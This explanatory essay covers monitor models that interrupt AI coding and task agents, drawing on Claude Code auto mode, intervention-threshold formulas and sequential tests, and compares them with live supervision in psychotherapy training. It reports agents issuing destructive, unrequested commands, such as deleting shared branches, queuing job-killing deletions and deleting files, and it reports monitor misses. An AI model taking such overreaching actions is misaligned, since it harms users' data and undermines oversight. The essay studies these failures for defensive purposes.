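# When an Overseeing AI Model Should Interrupt a Working One

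## What it means for one model to interrupt another

AI models now carry out long tasks with little human help, such as writing and running software, searching the web and changing files on a user's computer. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is called an agent. An agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, so some developers have a second model that watches the agent and can step in during the task.

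Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case, adapted from the company's log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused side versions of a code project. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. A second model reads the request and the command, and blocks the command before it runs. The request was vague, the deletion would be permanent, and the user may have wanted to remove only the copies on their own machine.

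Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company turned this arrangement on by default in August 2026 for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It also gives a larger example from inside the company, in which an agent queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The second model flagged the commands before they ran.

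Speed is one reason to give this job to a model. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered an incident in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. At that pace, a person who took a minute to notice would have lost more than half of the files.

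### Judging unfinished work

The acting model does the task, and a second model, the monitor, watches it. An interruption is any step the monitor takes that changes the work before the acting model finishes it. A false alarm is an interruption of work that was going acceptably.

A trajectory is the full sequence of the acting model's reasoning, actions and results on one task, and a prefix is the part produced so far. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the prefix after *t* steps as (*q*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₜ), where *q* is the task and each *c* pairs an action with its result. The trajectory ends with a verdict of success or failure. A real-time monitor has access only to the prefix, not to later steps or the verdict. *PrefixGuard* compares the monitor to a cockpit alarm, which has to sound while the pilot can still act, unlike an aircraft's black box, which investigators use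 afterwards.

Their example is a pair of runs on one phone-support task, restoring a customer's picture messages. Both runs begin with the same diagnosis and data refill. One then checks the network settings and fixes the fault. The other calls a tool that is unavailable, repeats its repairs while the phone stays on a 2G connection, and hands the problem over unsolved. A monitor that has seen only the shared steps has no reason to treat the two runs differently.

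In runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs as they run, a monitor can output "?" when it cannot yet reach a verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) work through a system that emits a neutral signal until it emits either an error or a signal that rules errors out for good. The monitor's correct output is "?" as long as only the neutral signal has appeared. A monitor of an AI agent may also lack the evidence for a verdict, but it still has to decide whether to let the agent's next action through. In practice, designers express this uncertainty as a number. Huang and colleagues' monitor estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps and warns when that estimate first reaches a set threshold.

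The monitor also has no information about how much work remains. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that the final length of a run is unknown until it ends. A test that scores a monitor "halfway through" each run therefore relies on information that the monitor could never have in actual use. A fair test counts steps from the start of the run instead.

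Serious errors can also show no visible sign at first. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven coding models of the 2025 generation. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the empty output as success and built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23.

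When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the prefixes and asked whether each run was already past saving, it caught at most 28.8% of the lost runs, and only when they also supplied the task's requirements. Its alarms were right 82% of the time. Newer models may well catch more. But the improvement from adding the requirements suggests that the monitor is limited partly by the information it is given. Some failures can be recognized only by checking the run against the instruction it violates.

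### The forms of interruption

The mildest response is for the monitor to file a note that a person or another program reads later. Strictly speaking, this isn't an interruption, since the work continues unchanged, but any interruption should be better than this alternative. A mistaken note wastes some of a reviewer's time. The bigger problem is that a correct note may be read too late to prevent harm, such as the deletion of files.

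The next form of interruption is a warning added to the context, the text from which the acting model works. In the version that *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) calls APPEND, the action runs as planned and the acting model receives an extra message that failure looks likely. Claude Code adds a similar warning when a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions. The repair system in *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has two strengths of warning. The weaker is a correction added to a tool's result. The stronger is a message inserted in the user's voice, which sends the acting model back to work when it was about to drift or finish too early. A mistaken warning may lead the acting model to abandon a sound plan, although the model can still disregard the warning.

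Undoing a step removes that choice. When the monitor raises an alarm, the ROLLBACK method of Vasudev and colleagues restores the environment to its state before the most recent action and lets the acting model try again. A false alarm discards a good step, and the second attempt may be worse. The method also requires an environment that can be restored, so it can't undo a sent email. Claude Code avoids this problem by checking the action before it runs. If the action is refused, the acting model receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route.

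According to Anthropic, a false alarm under this scheme leads to a single retry. In 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It let through 17% of dangerous actions in a separate set where the agent had overstepped its instructions, but that set held only 52 actions, so the figure is based on about nine misses.

A monitor can also replace the output. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing rules that agents must obey, lets a rule substitute a predefined action for the one the agent had planned. Any mistake the monitor makes then directly affects the work, and the acting model has to continue from a state it did not choose. A gentler option in AgentSpec tells the model that it has broken a rule and lets it plan the correction.

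Pausing for a human brings in someone who may know what the user wanted. Claude Code does this after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. A needless pause takes the person's time and leaves the task idle, and people who see many needless prompts stop reading them. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company then had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, but that would not as easily explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

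The strongest form of interruption is to end the run. Claude Code does this when it reaches its limit on blocked actions and has no interface for asking a person. A mistaken stop throws away the rest of the run and can leave some files changed and others not. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 0.4% per action, a run with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one. That is tolerable if a false alarm only causes a retry, but if each one ended the run, most runs of that length would never finish.

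### Live supervision in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1950s. A trainee therapist treats real clients while a more experienced therapist oversees the work. Usually the two meet afterwards to review a recording or the trainee's own account, which is called delayed supervision. In live supervision, the experienced therapist watches the session and can guide the trainee as it happens.

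Watching a session live lets a supervisor see mistakes that a trainee's report can leave out. Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek (2026), in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*, cite surveys in which a significant share of trainees admitted that they sometimes or often hid suspected mistakes from their supervisors out of uncertainty and shame. A recording also shows what a report omits, but the supervisor sees it only after the client has left. Delayed supervision, however, doesn't disturb the session, and it gives both supervisor and trainee time to think. A few randomised trials have compared live and delayed supervision, and Maaß, Kühne and colleagues (2022) reviewed them in *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training*.

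Advice given between sessions also has to be remembered until the next one. Models can similarly stop following advice as they work. In the AgentTether study, Zhao and colleagues gave acting models a diagnosis of their earlier failure and followed 173 new attempts. The share still following the guidance fell quickly, from nearly all at first to 71% by the fifth tool call and half by the thirteenth. This share could only fall, because the measure counts an attempt as lost at its first lapse.

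Live supervision developed in family therapy, where Jay Haley was one of its pioneers. In *Computer Monitor Supervision*, Scherl and Haley (2000) describe the methods supervisors used and the problems with each. A supervisor behind a one-way mirror could see a trainee make a simple mistake but could not tell them. Walking into the room helped the therapy but showed the client that the trainee was not in charge. The supervisor could instead knock on the door and call the trainee out to talk in private, though the client still knew why. Phoning the room was quicker, and a supervisor could use the call to point out that the therapist was ignoring the father. Clinics often replaced the ring with a light. Psychotherapy Networker's *Through the One-Way Mirror*, a therapist's memoir of the 1970s, recalls a clinic with a mirror, cameras and a phone in every treatment room.

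The earpiece, or bug-in-the-ear, kept the client from hearing the advice. It also made talking so easy that supervisors said too much, and trainees could become glassy-eyed listening to two people at once. The bug-in-the-eye replaced the voice with text on a screen meant only for the therapist. Scherl and Haley tried it with six trainees over eight sessions. The supervisor sent between 6 and 17 messages an hour, most of them seven to nine words long, and trainees usually acted on them within seconds. Shorter messages were more likely to have an effect. Some messages arrived too late to use, and one client was found reading the screen. Scherl and Haley were enthusiasts for the method, and their clinical note had no comparison group.

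Supervisors can now work remotely. Nadan, Shachar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Behind the (Virtual) Mirror* how their family therapy institute moved live supervision online during the pandemic. *Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* includes a transcript in which a client calls her harsh inner voice a part of herself. The supervisor types that the voice has as little to do with her as a vine has to do with the tree it grows on, and the therapist puts the image into his own words. The therapist decides which suggestions to use.

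When a supervisor observes a therapist's session, sending text to the therapist's screen is similar to adding a warning to a model's context, and knocking on the door is similar to pausing the model. Undoing a model's step has no equivalent in therapy, because a therapist cannot unsay a sentence.

### Four questions for any supervisor

Supervisors of therapists and designers of AI monitors both have to decide when to step in. They also have to consider whether the therapist or model will come to depend on the help, how an interruption affects the work or relationship in progress, and what happens when the supervisor or monitor is wrong.

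An error alone is a poor reason to interrupt. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of successful coding runs contained at least one error from which the acting model recovered. A monitor that interrupted at every error would keep disrupting work that was going to succeed, but one that waited for visible proof of failure would often act too late. Models may tend to interrupt too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had "teacher" models watch a simulated student solve problems, and found that the models stepped in earlier and more often than people did.

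They also tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints, which may encourage dependence. A trainee therapist is there to learn, and the literature on live supervision warns that beginners may become passive and follow the supervisor blindly. An acting model usually has only a task to finish, so depending on the monitor matters less as long as the monitor stays on.

In therapy, interruptions can damage the therapeutic alliance, which is the working bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Scherl and Haley warn that clients grow impatient with too many calls and knocks. A model in the middle of a coding task has no client who might grow impatient, but an inserted message becomes part of the text from which the model continues and can throw it off course. The effect of interruption can be measured with two rates, by running the same tasks with and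 without the monitor. The recovery rate, *r*, is the share of tasks failed without the monitor that succeed when it may interrupt. The disruption rate, *d*, is the share of tasks completed without the monitor that fail when it may interrupt. Interruption can disrupt more tasks than it recovers, and Vasudev and colleagues found cases in which it lowered a model's overall success rate.

Human trainees catch some of their supervisors' mistakes. One of Haley's trainees received the message "Talk about something sensitive, like her mother", could make no sense of it, and left the room to ask. A co-therapist in another session disliked an instruction and ignored it. An acting model can also question or ignore a warning, but it cannot overrule a block or make up for a monitor that does not intervene. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the dangerous action but wrongly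 treated it as something the user had agreed to.

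## The theory: when an interruption is worth its cost

Whether a monitor raises or lowers the overall success rate depends on the recovery rate *r*, the disruption rate *d*, and how often the acting model fails on its own. Vasudev and colleagues combine these three numbers in a formula, and a developer can estimate all three from a small trial.

### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a developer runs *N* tasks with and without the monitor, and a share *p* of them fail without it. The monitor then recovers *r*·*pN* tasks and disrupts *d*·(1 − *p*)*N*. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives:

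change in success rate = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

The change is positive only when:

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

An acting model that fails less often than this threshold does better without the monitor.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, with the small open model Qwen-3-8B. The model alone failed about 89% of the tasks. With the monitor, *r* was about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56, which puts the threshold at 0.56 / 0.68, or about 0.82. The failure rate was above this threshold, so the monitor should have helped. The formula gives 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches the gain the researchers report for undoing the last action.

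The match is expected, because the formula only rearranges counts from the same runs. A pilot is useful if it predicts results on later tasks, and this one got the direction right. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The estimate of *d* was uncertain, though, because the model completed only about five of the 50 tasks in each baseline run. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against using estimates of *r* and *d* from one kind of task for another.

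The paper uses the ratio *d*/*r* in two senses. As a ratio of rates, it was nearly 5 in the pilot, meaning the monitor was nearly five times as likely to disrupt a task that was going to succeed as to recover one that was going to fail. As a ratio of task counts, it was about 0.56, because there were so few successes to disrupt. The monitor helps overall when the ratio of counts is below 1. A ratio of rates above 1 means only that the acting model must fail more than half the time before the monitor can help. The paper also gives a ratio of 7.3 for another model, MiniMax-M2.1, and describes it as tasks disrupted per task recovered, but its pooled table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, a ratio of about 1.

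When *r* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, and no failure rate is high enough to justify interrupting. Vasudev and colleagues checked this case with a coding test in which Qwen-3-8B had one attempt at each fix, with no tools or debugging. It failed 90% of the time, yet a warning changed nothing. A retry gave the model no new information and did slightly worse, though the difference was within the noise.

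### Failure risk is only half of the decision

The formula describes an average over many tasks, but a monitor has to decide about one run at a time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the monitor should compare the expected result of intervening with the expected result of continuing, instead of interrupting whenever the estimated risk of failure passes a set level, as many monitors do. Two runs may both have an 82% risk of failure, even though a stronger model could rescue one and nothing could rescue the other.

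To measure this, the researchers replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried each option from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among points with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Making the risk estimates more accurate on average did not help, because runs that needed opposite treatment still had similar estimates. Training the same kind of predictor on the results of handing over, instead of on whether the run failed, reduced the average loss relative to the best choice from 0.51 to 0.09.

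The advantage held up on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while one that relied on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also compares runs that continue from the same state with and without an intervention, here a refresh of outdated information. It notes that an intervention that helps now may be useless or harmful later. Using one value of *r* and one of *d* for a whole task hides that change.

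### When a failure costs more than lost work

The formula of Vasudev and colleagues counts every failure as equally bad, whether the agent leaves a report unfinished or deletes a customer database. A simple extension, which their paper does not make, gives the outcomes different weights. Let preventing a failure be worth *K* times as much as keeping a success. The monitor is then worth using when *K*·*p*·*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*, or:

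*p* > *d* / (*K*·*r* + *d*)

With the pilot's *r* and *d*, the threshold falls from 82% to 32% if a failure is 10 times as bad as a lost success. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.56 / 12.56, or about 4.5%. A monitor that disrupts more than half of all good work could then be worth using on a model that fails one task in twenty.

This assumes that a disrupted task merely ends without success. If the disruption can cause the serious kind of failure, part of the advantage disappears. An agent that abandons a database change halfway through because of a mistaken warning may do the damage the monitor is meant to prevent. If every disruption ended that way, the threshold would return to 82%.

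A hard stop before an irreversible act changes both rates. When the aim is to prevent harm, *r* becomes the share of harmful acts that the monitor blocks in time, and the disruption rate becomes the share of good tasks that it wrongly stops. This *r* can be far higher than 12%, because the acting model doesn't have to understand a warning or find a better plan. If only completed tasks count, *r* is zero, because a stopped task does not succeed. Suppose a monitor blocks 80% of harmful acts and wrongly stops 10% of good tasks, and a harmful act is 100 times as bad as a lost success. The monitor then does more good than harm if more than about one task in 800 would otherwise end in harm.

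An overseer has to interrupt an irreversible action before it happens. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an irreversible commitment as an event with no duration, so a monitor that detects the commitment only as it happens is too late, however fast it is. A settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commitment made in stages can fix this by leaving time between the decision and its effect, which more monitoring cannot do.

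### Acting now or waiting

A monitor that has found something odd can interrupt at once or watch one more step. The next step may show that the work is fine, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm. In optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that covers such choices, one compares the loss from acting now with the expected loss from waiting a step and then choosing again.

Suppose a monitor estimates a 30% chance that a run will end in harm. Harm is a loss of 100 units, a needless stop is a loss of 20, and a justified stop is no loss. Stopping now has an expected loss of 14, because 70% of such stops would be needless. Never stopping has an expected loss of 30.

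Now suppose that one more step will reveal whether the run is harmful, and that a harmful run has a 10% chance of doing its damage during that step. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, so waiting is the best choice. If a harmful run were certain to do its damage in that step, the expected loss would be 30 and the monitor should stop the run at once, even though the risk estimate is still 30%. In this example, waiting is better as long as a harmful run's chance of doing its damage during the step is below about 47%. Real evidence is rarely so decisive, which makes waiting less valuable.

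*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out a related problem, in which a model decides partway through an answer whether to hand over to a stronger model. The calculation works backwards from the last step, where there is nothing left to wait for, and gives a threshold for each step. The model hands over when its estimated chance of success is at or below that threshold. Shaikh also explains that waiting has value because new evidence can change the decision, even though on average it does not move a sound estimate up or down.

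Shaikh concludes that accurate estimates of success matter more than a cleverer decision rule, which seems to conflict with what Zhang and colleagues found. The difference comes from Shaikh's assumption that the stronger model has the same chance of success whenever it takes over, so the risk of failure is enough to decide whether it should. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues studied, some tasks were already beyond rescue. That is closer to what a monitor faces when an agent changes files as it works. Shaikh's model also includes no irreversible actions during the task.

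Good estimates are hard to get from the acting model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Waiting also gives the acting model time to fix its own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tests a method for predicting which errors the acting model will leave unresolved. With Kimi as the acting model, the method flagged 59% of the errors that went unresolved, and 71% of its flags were correct. A monitor that used it to decide when to wait would still miss many runs that needed help.

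Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how late an interruption can still be useful. They saved the state of simulated robots every few steps, restarted from each saved point several times, and looked for the last point from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 had any such point if the robot carried on as before. In those 14, the median last such point was step 44 of 220. When the robot could also make a scripted recovery move, 34 runs had such a point, and the median moved to step 64.

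One monitor raised its alarm in failing runs at step 133 on average. Late alarms were common, but they don't by themselves show that a monitor is poor, because the last chance to recover came so early that an alarm at a random time would also have missed it in about 73% of recoverable failures. The timing of that last chance also depends on what the monitor can do. The recovery move made it later in these runs but left fewer runs recoverable in some other conditions.

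### How false alarms add up

If each check of a good run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep the chance for the whole task at 1%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.02%.

Checks on the same run are seldom independent. An unusual but harmless behavior may trigger several false alarms in one run and none in others, which lowers the share of runs affected. Whatever the pattern, 50 checks with a 1% false alarm rate can affect at most 50% of runs. If the checks were independent and every false alarm ended its task, *d* would be 0.39. With the pilot's *r* of 0.12, the acting model would then have to fail about 77% of the time before the monitor helped.

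How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much a correct alarm saves. In the cost model that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used, an alarm makes the robot start again. Stopping a failing run at its first step saves time worth about 0.23 of a reset, while wrongly stopping a good run loses about 1.3 resets' worth, because the robot must reset and repeat the work. There were about six good runs for every failure, so a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of roughly 3%. A real monitor, which missed some failures and caught others late, would have broken even at 1%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. All of these failures were timeouts in which nothing broke. If failures had damaged the robot, correct alarms would have saved more, and the monitor could have raised more false alarms and still broken even.

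A designer can also directly limit false alarms over the whole run. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with a sequential test, which a monitor can apply after every step. The test uses scores from a verifier, a model that rates the agent's progress. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the monitor calculates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful run.

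In a successful run, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and quits on reaching $100. If the chance of reaching $100 were above 1%, the gambler would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 100 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, however many steps the run has. This guarantee is exact only if the designer knows how scores behave in successful and failing runs, which in practice has to be estimated from past data.

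### *Learn then Bet*

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a betting test on rules that a person can read. They start with 5,356 yes-or-no checks on the prefix, such as whether enough tool calls have failed or the agent keeps repeating an action. A rule consists of one or more checks and is satisfied when all of them hold. The monitor fires at a step if any rule is satisfied, but a single firing doesn't stop the run.

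The researchers searched past runs for rules that fire on few steps of successful runs and on most steps of failed ones. The final monitor had seven rules, including one that fires when the agent has made at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. The monitor separated successful runs from failed ones only modestly. After the researchers set aside a permitted share of exceptions, it fired on at most 68% of steps in successful training runs and at least 88% in failed ones. They set the reference level for the bets halfway between, at 78%.

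The evidence starts at 1. With the researchers' settings, each step on which the monitor fires raises it by about 6.5%, and each quiet step cuts it by about 23%. The system stops the run if the evidence is at least 100 at any step between 50 and 500. Even if the monitor fires on every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100.

The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, with a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They used 180 tasks to learn the rules and 120 to evaluate them. Without the monitor, the agent solved 22 of the 120. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones (a false-stop rate of 13.64%). It saved 34.46% of the tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes.

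This monitor makes the agent slightly worse by Vasudev and colleagues' measure. It recovers no tasks, and successes fall from 22 to 19. The success rate among runs that continue to the end rises from 18.3% to 21.6%, but only because the monitor has removed many failures from that group. The benefit is that the agent uses about 24% fewer tokens per solved task.

The false-stop rate is well above 1% even though the alarm level is 100. The α level covers only the risk from the betting stage. For training, the researchers set a separate allowance of 10% for successful runs on which the rules fire unusually often. The full guarantee adds a margin for learning the rules from a limited sample, which contained only 34 successes. The measured rate is also uncertain, since three false stops in 22 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 33%.

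Chen and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so the main doubt is whether the assumptions hold in practice. The first, exchangeability within each class, is that new successful runs don't differ systematically from past successful runs, and that the same is true of failures. A new version of the acting model or a different kind of task could violate this assumption. The second, stability, is that leaving out any one training run seldom changes the monitor's behavior much. The guarantees cover how often the monitor steps in, but not whether stepping in improves the run.

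Two of the stopped runs show the limits of the rules. The monitor had fired on all 73 steps of both, so the evidence was identical, but one run would have failed and the other would have succeeded. In the first, the agent kept trying to replace text that was not in the file. In the second, the agent had already changed a default file permission and confirmed the new setting, and was looking through documentation when the monitor stopped it. Stopping the second run might have done no harm if the system had submitted the files as they stood.

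Slow evidence of this kind works for failures such as loops, where a few more steps mainly waste computing time. The monitor cannot prevent a single destructive command, because it acts only after the agent's current tool calls have finished. Preventing one requires a check before the command runs.

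## Controlled studies of live supervision in psychotherapy

Researchers compare groups of trainees, some with a supervisor watching live and others with supervision afterwards or none, because they can't run the same therapy session with and without a supervisor, as a developer can run a task with and without a monitor. A randomized trial assigns trainees to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups is less likely to come from the trainees themselves.

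Controlled trials of live supervision in psychotherapy are scarce. A 2022 review by Maaß, Kühne and colleagues found 138 publications on live supervision up to November 2020. Of these, 87% took a positive view of the method, but 55% were not empirical studies. Eight were randomized trials, with 339 participants in total, an average of about 42 per trial.

In those eight trials, live supervision beat no supervision in 78% of comparisons but beat delayed supervision in only 13%. The reviewers conclude that live supervision is probably about as effective as delayed supervision, which is a much less favorable assessment than most of the literature gives.

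The gap between 78% and 13% matters for any argument in favor of interrupting. A trainee with a live supervisor gets expert advice during the session, so a comparison with an unsupervised trainee tests the advice and its timing together. A comparison with a trainee who hears from the supervisor afterwards mainly tests the timing. The trials therefore support advising trainees but offer little support for interrupting them to do it.

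Late advice can still help a trainee, who usually sees the client again. An AI agent may have only one attempt at a task, and without an interruption it often gets no help with that task.

The percentages also reflect the number of comparisons won, not the size of the advantage, and small trials often miss real differences. A trial with two groups of 21 people has about a 70% chance of detecting a large advantage of 0.8 standard deviations. The chance is about 35% for an advantage of 0.5 and about 10% for an advantage of 0.2. If a win means a statistically significant result, a 13% win rate is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for live supervision but compatible with a small one.

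### Live and delayed supervision compared

*The effects of bug-in-the-eye supervision on therapeutic alliance and therapist competence* (Weck, Jakob and colleagues, 2016) compared live and delayed supervision of trainees in cognitive behavioral therapy, which works on a patient's thoughts and habits. The researchers randomly assigned 23 trainees to two groups. One group received text messages on a screen during sessions (bug-in-the-eye), and the other reviewed videos with a supervisor afterwards. The trainees treated 42 patients (19 in the live group and 23 in the delayed group) over 25 sessions. Two raters who did not know each trainee's group scored 195 session videos for therapeutic alliance and therapist competence.

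Both scores were higher in the live group. But when the researchers adjusted for the scores in the first session, the differences disappeared. The trainees in the live group may have been better therapists to begin with, as Weck and colleagues acknowledge. With only 11 or 12 trainees per group, chance can easily produce such an imbalance. The adjustment could also remove part of a real effect if the supervisors were already sending messages in the first session.

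According to the trial's registration, Goethe University's *Acceptance and Efficacy of Live Supervision*, trainees in the live group were to have eight live supervision sessions and four delayed ones, while the other group was to have twelve delayed sessions. Each trainee was to treat two patients for 26 sessions each. The supervisor was therefore absent from most of the therapy in both groups, which would make any benefit of live messages harder to detect.

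Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025) found 32 studies of supervision of all kinds and could combine the results of 13 in a meta-analysis, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*. They report each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. A correction published in January 2026 fixed a reference and added a missing author name but did not change the figures.

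Supervision had a large effect on alliance compared with no supervision (*g* = 1.12, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 2.03). Compared with another form of supervision, the effect was *g* = 0.05. Three of the four comparisons behind this second figure tested live against delayed supervision, so it is mostly an estimate of what live timing adds. The three were the trial by Weck and colleagues, a 1991 trial by Kivlighan, Angelone and Swafford, and a 2025 trial with psychology students by Maaß, Eisert and colleagues.

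The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.85, so live timing could help the alliance a great deal or harm it. The difference between the passive and active results was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). The content of the supervision also differed. Three of the four passive comparisons tested supervision that focused on the alliance, so their larger effect on it isn't surprising.

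The 2025 student trial is the most recent direct comparison of live and delayed supervision. Schreyer and colleagues report a negative effect size for it, meaning the comparison group scored higher. That would be the delayed supervision group if they counted live supervision as the treatment. The students had only one or two supervision sessions, which is little time for either method to work.

Such short trials also affect the results for competence, where *g* was 0.95 against no supervision and 0.12 against other supervision. Two of the four comparisons with other supervision came from student trials with only one or two supervision sessions, and both had negative results. When Schreyer and colleagues left out every trial with fewer than three sessions, two comparisons with other supervision and two with no supervision remained. Together they gave a *g* of 0.74, with an interval from 0.20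 to 1.29, and the four results hardly varied. A well-designed form of supervision may therefore improve competence more than another form does, if it lasts long enough. The trials covered several kinds of supervision, so this finding is not specific to live supervision. Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of all their combined results as very low.

Seeing the session rather than hearing about it may also matter less than one would expect. *Practice of therapeutic skills with memory versus video-based self-reflection* (Eisert, Kühne and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 trial by Weck and colleagues found no significant difference in students' competence between supervision based on video and supervision based on a verbal report. In Eisert and colleagues' own trial, 34 students practiced for four weeks and reflected on their work from either video or memory, and there was again no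 difference in competence. These students were practicing in role-plays, so they may have had less reason to hide mistakes than a trainee with a struggling client.

### Performance during supervision and skill afterwards

A supervisor who types a good question onto a trainee therapist's screen can improve the session even if the trainee learns nothing. A rating of that session measures their combined work. To find out whether the trainee gained a skill, researchers have to rate a later session in which the supervisor takes no part.

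The experiment by Maaß, Kühne, Ay-Bryson and colleagues (2023) measured only the combined performance of student and supervisor. In it, 69 psychology students, most of them at bachelor's level, began a cognitive behavioral therapy session with a standardized patient, someone trained to play the same patient for every student. All the students then repeated the task, but only one randomly chosen group had live supervision from a licensed psychotherapist.

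Observers rated the supervised students' skills higher, with an effect size *d* of at least 0.91. Like *g*, *d* is a difference measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.91 means the average supervised student did better than about 82% of the students who only practiced. But the supervised students gained no more confidence in their abilities than the others and did not rate their own skills higher.

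One explanation is that the observers were partly rating the supervisor's ideas. A student who has just followed instructions may reasonably not feel more capable. Self-ratings are weak evidence for this explanation, though, because they often disagree with independent observers' ratings. According to Eisert and colleagues, trainees and therapists tend to overestimate their competence. A third session without the supervisor could have settled the question, but the experiment had only two sessions.

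In a further analysis, Maaß and colleagues found that students pursued nearly 90% of the goals raised in supervision, but with only moderate quality. The analysis drew on three randomized trials, with 71, 71 and 80 students, in which students received either live or delayed supervision. Raters listened to recordings of the supervision, listed the goals that came up, and checked whether the students pursued them in later sessions.

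The number of goals a student followed was not associated with the student's skill. Students who carried out the goals better tended to improve more, and those who were already more skilled carried them out better. A supervisor who checked only for compliance would have thought supervision was working almost perfectly. The analysis combines live and delayed supervision, so it can't show whether advice given during a session is easier or harder to use well.

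The best evidence on lasting skill comes from a study of drug treatment counselors, *Training substance abuse clinicians in motivational interviewing using live supervision via teleconferencing* (Smith, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012). The researchers gave 97 counselors a two-day workshop in motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out the client's own reasons for change. They then randomly assigned 32 to live supervision, 32 to supervision based on audio recordings, and 33 to no further help.

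Both supervised groups practiced with actors in five weekly sessions. In the live group, the supervisor listened by telephone and spoke to the counselor through an earpiece. Smith and colleagues expected this to help because the counselor would get feedback immediately after each action, and the supervisor could reward good techniques and discourage bad ones as they appeared. Live supervision also avoided relying on recordings, which counselors may fail to make or may submit only when a session went well.

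The researchers then rated sessions with the counselors' real clients 8 and 20 weeks after the workshop. The supervisors had coached only the practice sessions, so these ratings measured what the counselors could do alone. Compared with the workshop group, the live group scored higher on empathy (*d* = 0.74) and on the "spirit" of motivational interviewing, a rating of how well the counselor's overall manner fits the method (*d* = 1.01). If the counselors had become dependent on the earpiece, this advantage would probably have disappeared without it. But five weeks is a short time to develop such a dependence.

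The comparison between live supervision and recordings had mixed results. The live group had a better ratio of reflections (statements that restate what the client has said) to questions. The recording group used more complex reflections, which add meaning to the client's words, possibly because these take thought and listening to a recording leaves more time for it than a prompt in the ear. Schreyer and colleagues summarize the trial as finding no difference in competence between the two supervised groups.

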